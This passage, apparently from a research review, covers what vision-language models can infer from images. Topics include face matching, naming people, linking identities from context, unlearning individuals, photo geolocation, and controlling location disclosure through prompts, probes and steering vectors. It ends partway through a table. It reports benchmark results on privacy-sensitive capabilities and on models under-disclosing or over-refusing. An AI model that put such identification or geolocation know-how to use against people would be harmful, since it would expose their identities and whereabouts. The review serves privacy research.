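A stored identity can also affect answers to questions that don't ask for a name. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026) compares three models' estimates of people's ages with those of a specialised age estimator that probably had no stored information about celebrities. On random photos from a celebrity collection, the estimates of Google's Gemma 3 differed from the specialised tool's by 4.4 years on average. On photos of celebrities it could name, the average difference was 5.6 years, perhaps because it used stored information about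 the person instead of the face. The effect was much smaller in the other two models. Deleting stored identities would probably do little harm to age estimation, and might make the estimates depend more on the photo.

### Matching two photos of a stranger

Dedicated face-recognition systems turn each face into a list of numbers and measure how close two lists are. They learn to do this from large collections of labelled faces, but they don't need the names of the people whose faces they compare.

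*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested 27 open vision-language models on the same task. Each model had to say whether two photos showed the same person. Each set had 6,000 pairs, half of them matches, so guessing would score 50%. The table compares Qwen2-VL-7B, the best of these models on average, with a dedicated system.

| Type of photo pair | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated system |
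|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos from the web | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Both faces from the front | 93.1% | over 99.9% |
| One from the front, one in profile | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| Very different poses | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| Different ages | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| About 30 years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |
| **Average** | **81.1%** | **97.3%** |

Qwen2-VL-7B made about seven times as many mistakes as the dedicated system. Nearly half of the 27 models averaged below 54%, little better than guessing. Larger models weren't always better, since the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the 7-billion one.

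The datasets' licences prevented the researchers from testing commercial models, which may be much better. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) did test GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on multiple-choice questions about faces and found much room for improvement, but both models are now old.

Having more photos of each person makes matching easier. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, asked small open models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two faces were to belong to the same person. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of non-matching pairs a model accepts equals the share of matching pairs it rejects. The best general-purpose model had a rate of 8.5% on a dataset with about 20 photos or video frames per person, but 34.4% on one with fewer than four. The researchers attribute the difference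 to averaging over comparisons of every photo of one person with every photo of the other, which tends to cancel out errors in single comparisons.

Even an 8.5% error rate is far too high for finding a stranger in a large collection. A model that wrongly accepted 8.5% of strangers would produce 85,000 false matches when comparing a photo with those of a million other people. According to *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025), dedicated systems find over 98% of true matches while wrongly accepting 0.01% of strangers, which would mean 100 false matches in the same search. A general model would be more useful for checking a suspected identity than for searching.

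People find this task hard too. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) cites a test in which untrained people judged 89.9% of pairs correctly under ideal conditions, and another in which they judged only 66% correctly when poses, lighting and expressions varied more.

Dedicated systems match faces successfully with a specialised visual skill, so the task requires neither stored names nor general reasoning. But general models have had little or no specialised training in face matching, and Öztürk and colleagues describe them as relying on general visual and reasoning abilities instead. Removing their ability to match faces might therefore damage other visual work, even though the task is narrow.

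### Why familiar faces are easier to match

Fame does affect matching, at least for some models, contrary to the prediction. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models a reference face and asked them to find the same person among four other faces. Some questions used celebrities the model could name, and others used invented people. All the faces were of East Asian men, so that the models couldn't rely on sex or ethnicity. The same image generator produced all the test pictures.

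The researchers also tested recognition without using the models' answers. They took the numbers that represent each face inside the model and checked which of the four candidates was closest to the reference. Guessing would score 25% on either measure.

| Model | Answers: celebrities | Answers: unknown faces | Internal comparison: celebrities | Internal comparison: unknown faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
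| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.1% | 41.1% | 97.2% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.9% | 65.7% | 92.8% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% | 42.1% |

Shahgir and colleagues argue that when a model is given two faces to compare and can name both, it compares the names rather than the faces. When they converted Gemma 3's internal numbers for a photo of the singer Jungkook into words, his name appeared in the late layers, followed by "BTS", his group.

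But comparing names may not explain the whole gap. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the internal comparison scored 19 points higher for celebrities, about the same gap as in the model's answers. Either learning about the celebrities had made their faces easier to distinguish inside the model, or the invented men looked more alike.

An experiment with abstract scribbles separates these explanations better, because the shapes stay the same while the model learns names for them. Qwen3-VL-2B matched 29% of the scribbles at first. After the researchers taught it to call each one by an ordinary noun, such as "cup" or "anchor", it matched 86%. With names made of random letters and digits, it matched 63%. So learned names can help a model match things that it otherwise has trouble telling apart.

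People also find unfamiliar faces harder to recognise than familiar ones, as *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) notes. This effect complicates the results of Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's benchmark, because at least one of its photo collections consists of celebrities. The models may have recognised some of them, and could score lower on strangers.

Models can learn to match images without names, though. Shahgir and colleagues trained two small models to match 1,000 pairs of scribbles directly. Both models then matched new scribbles and even mazes, for which they had no names. They also got better at matching faces, by 16% for Qwen3-VL-2B and 8.7% for Gemma 3 4B, although the training contained no faces.

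This suggests that face matching draws on a general ability to compare visual details, which a model also needs to spot changes between two medical scans or two video frames. Removing face matching wouldn't necessarily make the model worse at those tasks, because a skill that improves through general practice could still be removed separately. But a developer would have to find an edit that affected only faces.

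### Names, documents and surroundings

A model that cannot recognise a face may still identify the person from the rest of the picture. *Evolution of ReID* (2025), a survey of methods for recognising the same person across images, notes that written prompts can direct a model's attention to clothing, accessories and behaviour. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* reports that even on a face-matching test, general-purpose image models did best when the crop included some of the area around the face, although too much background made some models worse.

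In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well models combine such evidence. They invented 40 people, so no model could have memorised them, and made ten images and a written profile for each, with faces, fingerprints, names, addresses and travel records. The models had to decide which images belonged to the same person and connect them to facts in the profiles. Some questions required several steps, such as linking a face to a place and the place to a name.

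| Model | Correct, counting refusals as wrong | Refused | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 87% | 1% | 88% |
| Llama 4 | 84% | 0% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 4% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 39% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 45% | 91% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o scored low mainly because they often refused to answer. Their accuracy on the questions they did answer may slightly overstate their ability, because they might have refused the harder ones, but they could clearly make many of these links.

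Extra reasoning helped the models that rarely refused. When Sun and colleagues told the models to list the relevant details, link them and then answer, Qwen3-VL's score rose from 86% to 93% and Llama 4's from 85% to 91%. A version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion, which suggests the task doesn't require a large store of facts.

GPT-5's score instead fell from 50% at low reasoning effort to 10% at high effort, while its refusal rate rose from 30% to 68%.

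These results support the general-reasoning hypothesis, but they don't separate the effect of context from the effect of faces, because some questions included a face and Sun and colleagues didn't repeat the test with the faces covered. The invented records are probably also tidier than the documents and snapshots someone would find online.

### Deleting one person from a model

In a follow-up study, *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer can delete a single identity. They expanded the collection to 60 invented people and trained six open models to answer questions about them. They then applied seven unlearning methods to make the models forget five of the 60.

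The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B. "Identified" means the model could name someone from a face, document or personal detail. "Facts" means it could answer a question about someone, given their name, face or fingerprint.

| Stage or method | Identified: five to forget | Identified: other 55 | Facts: five to forget | Facts: other 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about them | 13.6% | 16.2% | 8.1% | 7.7% |
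| After learning about them | 70.0% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| After NPO | 70.0% | 73.1% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| After MMUnlearner, vision only | 15.5% | 54.9% | 19.5% | 62.8% |
| After R2MU | 13.6% | 16.7% | 8.6% | 8.2% |

NPO, which trains a model away from the target answers, had almost no effect. R2MU, which alters the model's internal representations, left it unable to identify anyone. MMUnlearner, which changes only the weights that seem most important to the target, came closest to the goal. It reduced identification of the five people to about the level before training, but identification of the other 55 also fell by 18.2 points. If identifying those 55 counts as useful, the suppression cost is 18.2 ÷ 54.5, or about 0.33.

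With the same vision-only method, the older LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered 94% of questions about the other people, compared with 63% for Qwen3-VL-8B, although the two models had forgotten similar amounts about the five.

These results measure accuracy on other people, so they don't show whether the model keeps general vision skills such as reading a sign or describing a scene. Other benchmarks cover more kinds of people. In MLLMU-Bench, a model must forget 25, 50 or 75 of 500 invented people (*AIM*, 2026) and is also tested on what it still knows about real celebrities (*Where Identity Lives*, 2026). This still tests stored identities, not general vision. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024) argues that developers should delete only the link between a face and private information. On this view, trying to delete the face's appearance would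 be pointless, because the user already has the photo, and could seriously damage the model's vision.

Whether forgetting the other 55 people counts as damage depends on the developer's purpose. A developer answering one person's deletion request wants the model to remember everyone else, but one who doesn't want it to name any private individual would consider R2MU's result a success if the rest of the model still worked.

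A deleted identity can also survive in part. Qwen3-VL-8B was tested on questions that asked for a fact about a forgotten person, all of which it had answered correctly before unlearning. After one version of MMUnlearner was applied, it answered only 4% correctly. When the questions were reversed to give the fact and ask for the person, it still answered 60% correctly. Some apparent leaks, however, are just good guesses. Models nearly always gave the right answer about a forgotten person's medication, but 41 of the 60 people took none. They recovered ID numbers, which are unique to each person, only 31% of the time.

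Sun and colleagues also report that deletion can make a model more likely to confirm that two pieces of evidence belong to the same forgotten person. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the rate of confirmation rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 92.5%. But every pair in this test was a true match, so a model that always answered yes would score 100%. Qwen3-VL-2B also answered yes more often about the people it was supposed to remember, so it may have become more likely to answer yes in general.

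Deleting a model's knowledge of several people is harder than deleting its knowledge of one. When the researchers removed five people instead of one, more information about them remained in 16 of 20 comparisons. Knowledge of real people may be harder still to delete, since a model may have learned about them from scattered photos and articles throughout its training, rather than from one organised set of questions.

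### What a developer could remove cheaply

Naming private individuals from memory is the only one of these abilities that a developer could probably remove without making the model much less useful. Few legitimate tasks require a model to name a stranger from her face. The CLIP experiment suggests that developers can prevent this most easily before training, by not pairing names with photos. The model can still learn from the photos what faces, clothes and rooms look like.

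Removing the names of public figures would reduce a model's usefulness more. A model that couldn't name a president would be worse at captioning news archives or describing a newspaper photo to a blind reader. A developer could keep those names and remove the rest, but would have to decide who counts as a public figure. Once a model has learned the names, the available unlearning methods often remove too little or damage what it knows about other people.

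Removing face matching would probably do more damage to the model's other abilities, because the model seems to use the same skill to compare other images. The removal would also protect few people, since anyone with access to a dedicated face-matching system already has a better tool.

Removing the ability to identify people from context would do the most damage to a model's useful abilities. As with account linking, ordinary work such as matching an invoice to a contract needs the same reading and comparing.

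## Whether stronger general models infer more

The next model will probably know more, see more detail and reason better, whatever a developer removes from the current one. If unwanted inferences depend on those general abilities, each new model should be better at making them, even if nobody trains it to locate photos or name authors. But if they depend on particular training data, such as street scenes labelled with coordinates, a developer could leave that data out and still improve the model at everything else.

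### One general ability or many

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that roughly correspond to these possibilities. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve at everything together only because customers want everything and developers pay for it.

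Benchmark scores would look much the same whether unwanted inferences depended on narrow knowledge or on general reasoning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that one component accounts for about half the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. It also found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. But newer models do better at almost everything, so two benchmarks that span many years will agree even if they test unrelated abilities. A correlation between general capability and the ability to work out where a photo was taken could arise in the same way.

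Exceptions to the trend are more informative. Epoch AI found a weaker second component that separates models good at multi-step computer tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that leaned most towards computer tasks were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI treats this result as weak evidence for the contingent world.

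### Models that fall off the trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for general capability. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI says the index's 59 benchmarks include GeoBench, a photo location test, so comparing GeoBench with ECI is slightly circular.

Epoch AI's *GeoBench* tests how well models can guess where a photo was taken. It uses photos from five GeoGuessr maps, one with ordinary photos instead of street views, and each guess earns up to 5,000 points depending on its distance from the true location. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 88% and Gemini 3 Pro 84%, although Pro is the flagship and scores slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The gap could be due to chance, because some expensive models were tested on as few as 20 photos from a map. But *GeoGuessBench*, another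 leaderboard, also puts the two almost level, with average errors of 121 km for Flash and 134 km for Pro.

In *Learning to Wander*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models, which makes the comparison more useful. They asked the models to work out where street-level panoramas from more than 50 countries were taken, given one panorama at a time. The table sets the models' results beside the ECI scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI lists several versions of some models, so the table uses the June 2025 scores for Gemini and the August 2024 score for GPT-4o.

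| Model | ECI | Correct country | Correct street |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147 | 92% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146 | 96% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142 | 59% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 141 | 94% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 | 54% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 133 | 70% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 131 | 69% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 129 | 92% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 125 | 69% | 19% |

The rank correlation between ECI and country accuracy is only 0.37 for these nine models. Without the two Claude models it rises to 0.71, so general capability predicts country accuracy fairly well for the other seven, though that is a small sample.

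The largest exceptions are GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o scores 13 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4 on ECI. That is about a year of progress, since Epoch AI found that the best models have recently gained 14 points a year. Yet GPT-4o named the right country far more often and the right street almost three times as often.

Refusals probably don't explain the gap in accuracy. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) recorded how often each model failed to give a location. Claude Sonnet 4 always gave one, but its country accuracy averaged only 57.5% across four sets of photos, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4o.

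These results show that a model can be good at general tasks without being good at working out where photos were taken, which suggests that better reasoning doesn't automatically bring better location guesses. But a model with weak location skills may also be less useful for harmless tasks. If Claude Sonnet 4 was poor at vision in general, as Epoch AI's second component suggests, its users also got worse results on harmless visual tasks.

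Zheng and colleagues had models propose the locations, which probably favours places that models know well and may also have affected the results. All nine models are now old. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which named the most countries, ranks only 96th of 240 models on ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)*.

Newer models don't always do better, though. GPT-5 scores higher than the older o4-mini on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but it did worse when Bellingcat repeated its location tests in 2025, according to GIJN.

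### Street scenes and ordinary photos

A model's rank also depends on the kind of photo. Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on several collections. One imitates the photos people post on social media, and about 85% of its photos contain text. Another is a random sample of 500 images from a worldwide street-level collection.

| Model | Social-media-style photos, within 1 km | Street-level images, within 100 km |
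|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36% | 9.4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest ECI of the four models. It did almost as well as GPT-4.1 on the first collection, but much worse than even Gemini 1.5 Flash on the second. This may be because it was good at reading signs and recognising named places but poor at using plants, roads and buildings as clues. Grainge and colleagues suspect that the differences in results between the collections come from the models' training data.

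The street-level scores look surprisingly low. GPT-4o placed only 6.2% of those images within 100 km of their true location, whereas *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* reports a median error of 216 km for the same model on Street View images. The comparison between models is therefore safer to rely on than the absolute scores.

A capable model can also score poorly because it often fails to answer. o3 had the best average country accuracy in Grainge and colleagues' study (77.5%), but it gave no location about a third of the time and placed only 37% of the social-media-style photos within 1 km. Gemma 3 27B named the right country for 69% of Zheng and colleagues' panoramas, but it scored zero on the social-media-style photos because it gave so few usable locations.

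### Systems trained only to find places

Specialised systems are the opposite kind of exception, because they locate photos well but can do little else. Haas and colleagues trained PIGEON on scenes from GeoGuessr, and over 40% of its guesses fall within 25 km of the correct location. The researchers kept its weights private because of the risk of misuse.

In early 2025 general models were still behind specialized ones at geolocation. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* describes an agent that could turn the camera to see more of a Street View scene. After three guesses its median error was lower than that of players in GeoGuessr's Champion Division, but it never matched PIGEON, a model built for geolocation.

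GeoRC, a 2026 article from Georgia Tech, calls general vision-language models "state-of-the-art at image geolocation tasks". Results for GeoCLIP, a specialised system that locates a photo by matching it to stored places, partly support this. GeoCLIP named the correct country for 61% of Zheng and colleagues' panoramas. It did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4, which is far more capable in general, but much worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

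The comparison is closer on Im2GPS3k, a collection of about 3,000 Flickr photos. Wizwand's *Geo-localization on Im2GPS 3k*, a page that collects published results, lists these scores from April 2026:

| System | Within 10 km | Within 200 km | Within 2,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 32.6% | 48.8% | 76.7% |
| GAEA (specialised) | 28.3% | 48.9% | 82.4% |
| GeoCLIP (specialised) | 27.7% | 48.6% | 80.7% |
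| GeoSkill (specialised) | 27.1% | 56.3% | 81.2% |

GPT-5.2 finds the exact location most often but also makes very large errors most often. It may recognise more individual landmarks, while the specialised systems are better at choosing a plausible region when they recognise nothing. However, GLOBE, another specialised system, did worse than GPT-5.2 at every distance listed.

Training on location data can therefore make a system with few other abilities good at this inference, but a general model can also do it well without being trained specifically for the task. GPT-5.2's success still doesn't show that it relies on general reasoning, because a general model may have been trained on a lot of relevant material, such as travel pages, captioned photos and guides to GeoGuessr.

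A better test would take one general model, train a copy further on photos with known locations, and compare the two. If the copy became much better at locating photos while its other scores stayed the same, exposure to such photos would be the likely cause of the improvement. GeoSkill's score doesn't allow this comparison because the list gives no score for the Qwen 3.5 model it uses.

### Model size and rare facts

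Many narrow cues are rare facts. For example, few web pages list the countries that use a particular bollard, while many mention the Eiffel Tower. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each factual question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more of these documents.

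Larger models were better at recalling rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents in the training data. Letting a model consult documents while it answered made it less dependent on its training data.

The 2026 results in *Blind Men and the Elephant* suggest that model size still matters for little-known subjects. Hintersdorf and colleagues' experiment with CLIP models suggests that how often a subject appears in the training data matters even when model size stays the same.

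If finding an exact spot depends on rare facts and finding a country depends on common ones, larger models should improve more at finding exact spots. Grainge and colleagues tested small and large versions of the same models, so their results allow a rough check. In the table, country accuracy is an average over four collections, and the last column covers only the social-media-style photos.

| Models, from smallest to largest | Correct country | Within 1 km |
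|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Flash, Pro | 71% → 72% → 74% | 22% → 36% → 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 32B, 72B | 59% → 57% → 66% | 9% → 31% → 36% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, mini, full | 47% → 68% → 77% | 30% → 52% → 61% |

The Gemini models fit the prediction best, since the largest version finds the exact place more than twice as often as the smallest but is barely better at identifying the country. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* also found little difference in country accuracy, which was 80% for the smallest of the three and 81% for the largest. The GPT-4.1 models fit less well, because their country accuracy also rises steeply with model size.

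Knowledge of rare facts could explain the pattern, but larger models may also be better at reading text such as a blurred shop sign, and most of the photos in the last column contain text. Larger models aren't always more accurate. On Zheng and colleagues' panoramas, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL named the right street for 25.7% of scenes, compared with 26.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

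Larger models also seem to make better use of new evidence. When the agents could turn the camera, mean error fell over five guesses by 28.1% for GPT-4o and 30.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by only 14.3% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. The extra views contained no explanation of what any bollard or road marking meant, so the larger models may have been better at choosing where to look and combining what they saw. They may also have known what more of the new cues meant.

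Developers who want to delete narrow knowledge have more to delete with each generation, because newer models recall more rare facts. A small model may know what bollards look like in a few countries, while a larger one may also know obscure pubs and the habits of minor forum users. Using a smaller model would avoid some of this knowledge, but it would also lose useful rare facts, such as the symptoms of an uncommon disease.

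### Why models differ more on photos than on text

Results from Anthropic's two location tests seem to support opposite answers about whether stronger models infer more. Median error varied tenfold across models on photos but only 1.6-fold on tweets. The spread was perhaps smaller on tweets because the search tool helped the weaker models, as the documents did in Kandpal and colleagues' study. Differences in the models' vision can also affect only the photo test.

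Part of the contrast may come from using the median. Suppose one model places 52% of photos within 30 km, another places 48% within 30 km, and both miss the rest by at least 300 km. The first model's median error is at most 30 km and the second's is at least 300 km, although their shares within 30 km differ by only 4 percentage points. Something like this may have happened in Anthropic's photo test, since the share of guesses within 1 km varied much less than the median did. On tweets, even the weakest model placed half the users within about 31 km, so no model's median error was very large.

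Comparing the share of guesses within a fixed distance of the true location would avoid this problem. The chart in Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* shows these shares for photos at several distances, and Anthropic's chart for tweets shows them for users.

Running both evaluations with and without search would test the search explanation most directly. If removing search widened the gaps between the models' scores on tweets, stored facts would account for much of the difference between the models. If adding search narrowed the gaps between their scores on photos, the weaker models had probably noticed the cues but not known what they meant.

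The kind of search matters, though. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, GPT-4o received the top ten results from Google Lens, a tool that searches for similar images. Its median error rose from 197 km to 368 km, and its country accuracy fell from 80% to 4%. The researchers attribute this to irrelevant results. But a model that guesses within 368 km half the time should name the right country far more often than 4% of the time, so a fault in the format or scoring of the answers may have contributed.

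Researchers could separate vision from the other abilities by replacing each photo with a detailed written description. If the models still differed as much as before, vision would not be the main cause. Researchers could also measure geographical knowledge without pictures. *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?* (Willison, 2025) describes a test that gives a model only a latitude and longitude and asks whether the point is on land or water. The answers for many points form a map of what the model has stored. A similar test of road markings or building styles would measure knowledge more relevant to locating photos. Researchers could then check whether models with equal knowledge still differ in how well they use it.

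## Teaching models to withhold the answer

A developer who doesn't know whether an inference depends on narrow facts or general reasoning can leave the ability in place and control what the model says.

The simplest method is to add an instruction to every conversation, such as "never give a location more precise than a city", and rely on the model to obey it. Other methods train the model, which changes its weights. In refusal training, the developer collects requests that the model should decline, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model until it declines similar requests too. Fine-tuning can also teach finer distinctions, such as naming the country where a family photo was taken but not the street.

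Like instructions, classifiers and activation steering do not change the model's weights. A classifier is a separate model that reads each request, and sometimes the reply, and blocks any that look like misuse. Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes as it writes, which pushes the reply towards a particular kind of answer.

### How much of a location to reveal

In early work, *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024) let an administrator set one limit for every photo on how precise a location the system could reveal, such as the country or the city. That may suit an organisation with clear privacy rules, but Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* that it doesn't suit a public chatbot, because the right limit depends on the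 photo. Someone who shares a picture of the Eiffel Tower replica in Las Vegas probably expects people to recognise the place, but naming the site of a protest could put the people in the photo at risk.

The VLM-GeoPrivacy benchmark tests whether models follow contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from. It contains 1,200 photos from public collections. Most show people, and others show things like private property or sensitive events. For each photo, annotators considered whether the place was distinctive, whether the photographer had meant to show it, and whether any faces were visible. They then chose one of three levels: withhold the location, give only the country or city, or give the exact place. The default was to withhold the location for children, unlawful acts and politically sensitive events.

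Two annotators independently labelled 200 of the photos, and their agreement on the level was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but they record what the annotators thought appropriate, which may not be what the photographers wanted.

The researchers then asked 14 models where each photo was taken. The table shows how often six of them gave too much or too little detail in the annotators' judgment. The "should have withheld" column covers only photos whose location the annotators wanted withheld, and refusals count as misses in the last column.

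| Model | Too much detail | Too little detail | Revealed a location it should have withheld | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 86.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0% | 9.6% | 82.9% | 23.0% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 72.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.5% | 22.0% | 54.5% | 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 20.4% | 10.1% |

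o3 matched the annotators most often, on 49.7% of photos. That is not much better than refusing every request. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, used the same benchmark and counted 485 photos labelled "withhold" among the 1,198 still available, so a model that always refused would match about 40%.

Claude Sonnet 4 protected privacy best but was often unhelpful. Some detail was appropriate for about 60% of the photos, and the model gave too little on roughly two-thirds of those. The same model always gave a location in Grainge and colleagues' tests, so the people in these photos or the wording of the question may have led it to withhold detail here.

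GPT-4.1 mini was less likely than the full GPT-4.1 to reveal too much, but that may not be because it was more discreet. Yang and colleagues suspect that smaller models decline more often because they have less confidence in their guesses about where a photo was taken. If so, a future version that locates photos better could reveal more even with the same privacy training. In these tests, larger models and reasoning models were clearly better at finding locations, but not consistently better at judging what to reveal.

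Models also adjusted too little to what the photo showed. They became somewhat more cautious when a face was visible, but much less so than the annotators did. When no face was visible, the models that the researchers examined more closely gave too little detail more often than too much.

Some models were better at identifying the right level than at answering at that level. When the researchers listed the three levels and explained how to choose, GPT-5 picked the annotators' level for 64.7% of photos, compared with 45.3% when it just answered the question. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the figures were 66.6% and 47.5%, though Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such gap. Adding three similar photos with human-approved answers to the prompt reduced GPT-5's over-disclosure (giving too much detail) by 24.9%. But a developer using this method would need suitable examples for every photo users might upload.

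### Reading the right level from inside the model

Chen and colleagues instead looked for the appropriate level in the internal numbers of four small open models, which had between 3 and 11 billion parameters. Just before a model starts its reply, each of its layers holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that summarises the photo and the question. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the annotators' level from the hidden state. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

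On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the probe predicted the right level for 58.8% of new photos, while the model's own answers were right for 39.9%. The probe's accuracy on the other three models was 54% to 58%, also higher than that of the models' answers.

The probe result shows that the information needed for a better decision is available before the model starts writing. It doesn't show that the models had classified the location as something to withhold and then revealed it anyway. The probe had learned from hundreds of labelled photos, whereas the models had only received a question about the location. The hidden state may contain facts such as "crowd" and "banner", and the probe may have learned that annotators withhold the location of crowds with banners.

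The researchers used this information to build a router, which chooses a level for each photo. They averaged the hidden states of the photos at each of the three levels. The step from the "exact" average to the "country or city" average pointed in roughly the same direction as the step from there to the "withhold" average, so the levels lay roughly along a line. The router measures how far along this line a new photo falls:

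score = (hidden state − average hidden state) · direction of the line

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. A higher score means the model should reveal less. For Qwen3.5-4B, the router withholds the location if the score is at least 0.371, allows the exact place if it is below 0.056, and limits the answer to the country or city for scores in between.

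For Llama 3.2 11B, the two thresholds are 2.548 and 2.540, so the router can hardly ever choose the middle level. It would almost always either withhold everything or reveal everything.

Once the router has chosen a level, a second component changes the reply. The researchers had collected the models' ordinary answers and averaged the hidden states behind answers that withheld the location, named a country or city, or named an exact place. Subtracting the "country or city" average from the "withhold" average gives a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents the difference between the two kinds of answer. The system adds a multiple of it to the hidden state each time the model produces a token:

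new hidden state = hidden state + strength × steering vector

A second vector pushes the model towards an exact answer when the router classifies the photo as harmless. If the router selects the middle level, the system leaves the model's usual answer unchanged.

The table shows the results on 243 photos that the researchers had not used to build or tune the system.

| Model | Too much detail, before and after | Too little detail, before and after | Matched the annotators, before and after |
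|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.0% → 16.9% | 37.0% → 28.9% | 39.9% → 54.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 43.6% → 30.7% | 9.1% → 10.8% | 47.3% → 58.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 40.7% → 28.0% | 20.6% → 17.7% | 38.7% → 54.3% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 26.2% → 18.8% | 40.8% → 27.1% | 33.0% → 54.1% |

Steering reduced over-disclosure by 27–31% relative to its original level. On three of the four models, it also reduced the share of answers with too little detail, which a blanket restriction could not have done. Adding a fixed privacy policy to the prompt for Llama 3.2 11B reduced over-disclosure to 23.9%, but it doubled the share of answers with too little detail to 40.7%, and the model matched the annotators less often than before.

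Even with steering, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 11B revealed more than half of the locations that the annotators wanted withheld, down from more than 80% without it. Mistakes by the router explain only part of this, because when the researchers supplied the correct level by hand, the steered models matched it only 65–74% of the time.

The researchers also tried the method on DoxBench, whose photos Luo and colleagues had sorted by privacy risk. They rebuilt the router and the steering vectors from some of these photos and tested them on 101 others. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 44.0%, the largest improvement of the four. But 65 of the 101 photos were at the "withhold" level, so a model that refused every request would have scored 64%.

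### What the control costs

To test whether steering damaged other abilities, Chen and colleagues left it on while the four models answered general questions about images. They used three benchmarks: VQAv2 (everyday photos), TextVQA (reading text in pictures) and MMMU (university subjects). The loss was under 3 percentage points in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the largest was 4.29 points, for InstructBLIP on MMMU.

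Each test used only 200 or 210 questions, so the largest loss amounts to nine questions. Other results suggest that differences of this size could be due to chance. For example, adding the privacy policy to the prompt raised Llama's MMMU score by 5.7 points and Qwen3.5-4B's by 4.8, though there is no obvious reason for a rule about locations to help with university subjects. A real loss of a few points could also have gone unnoticed.

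Fine-tuning sometimes worked better than steering. The researchers fine-tuned the same four models on 605 example answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit the annotators' levels. The fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 11B matched the annotators more often than the steered ones. The table compares the two methods on Qwen3.5-4B, with the suppression cost calculated from the average loss on the three benchmarks.

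| Qwen3.5-4B | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
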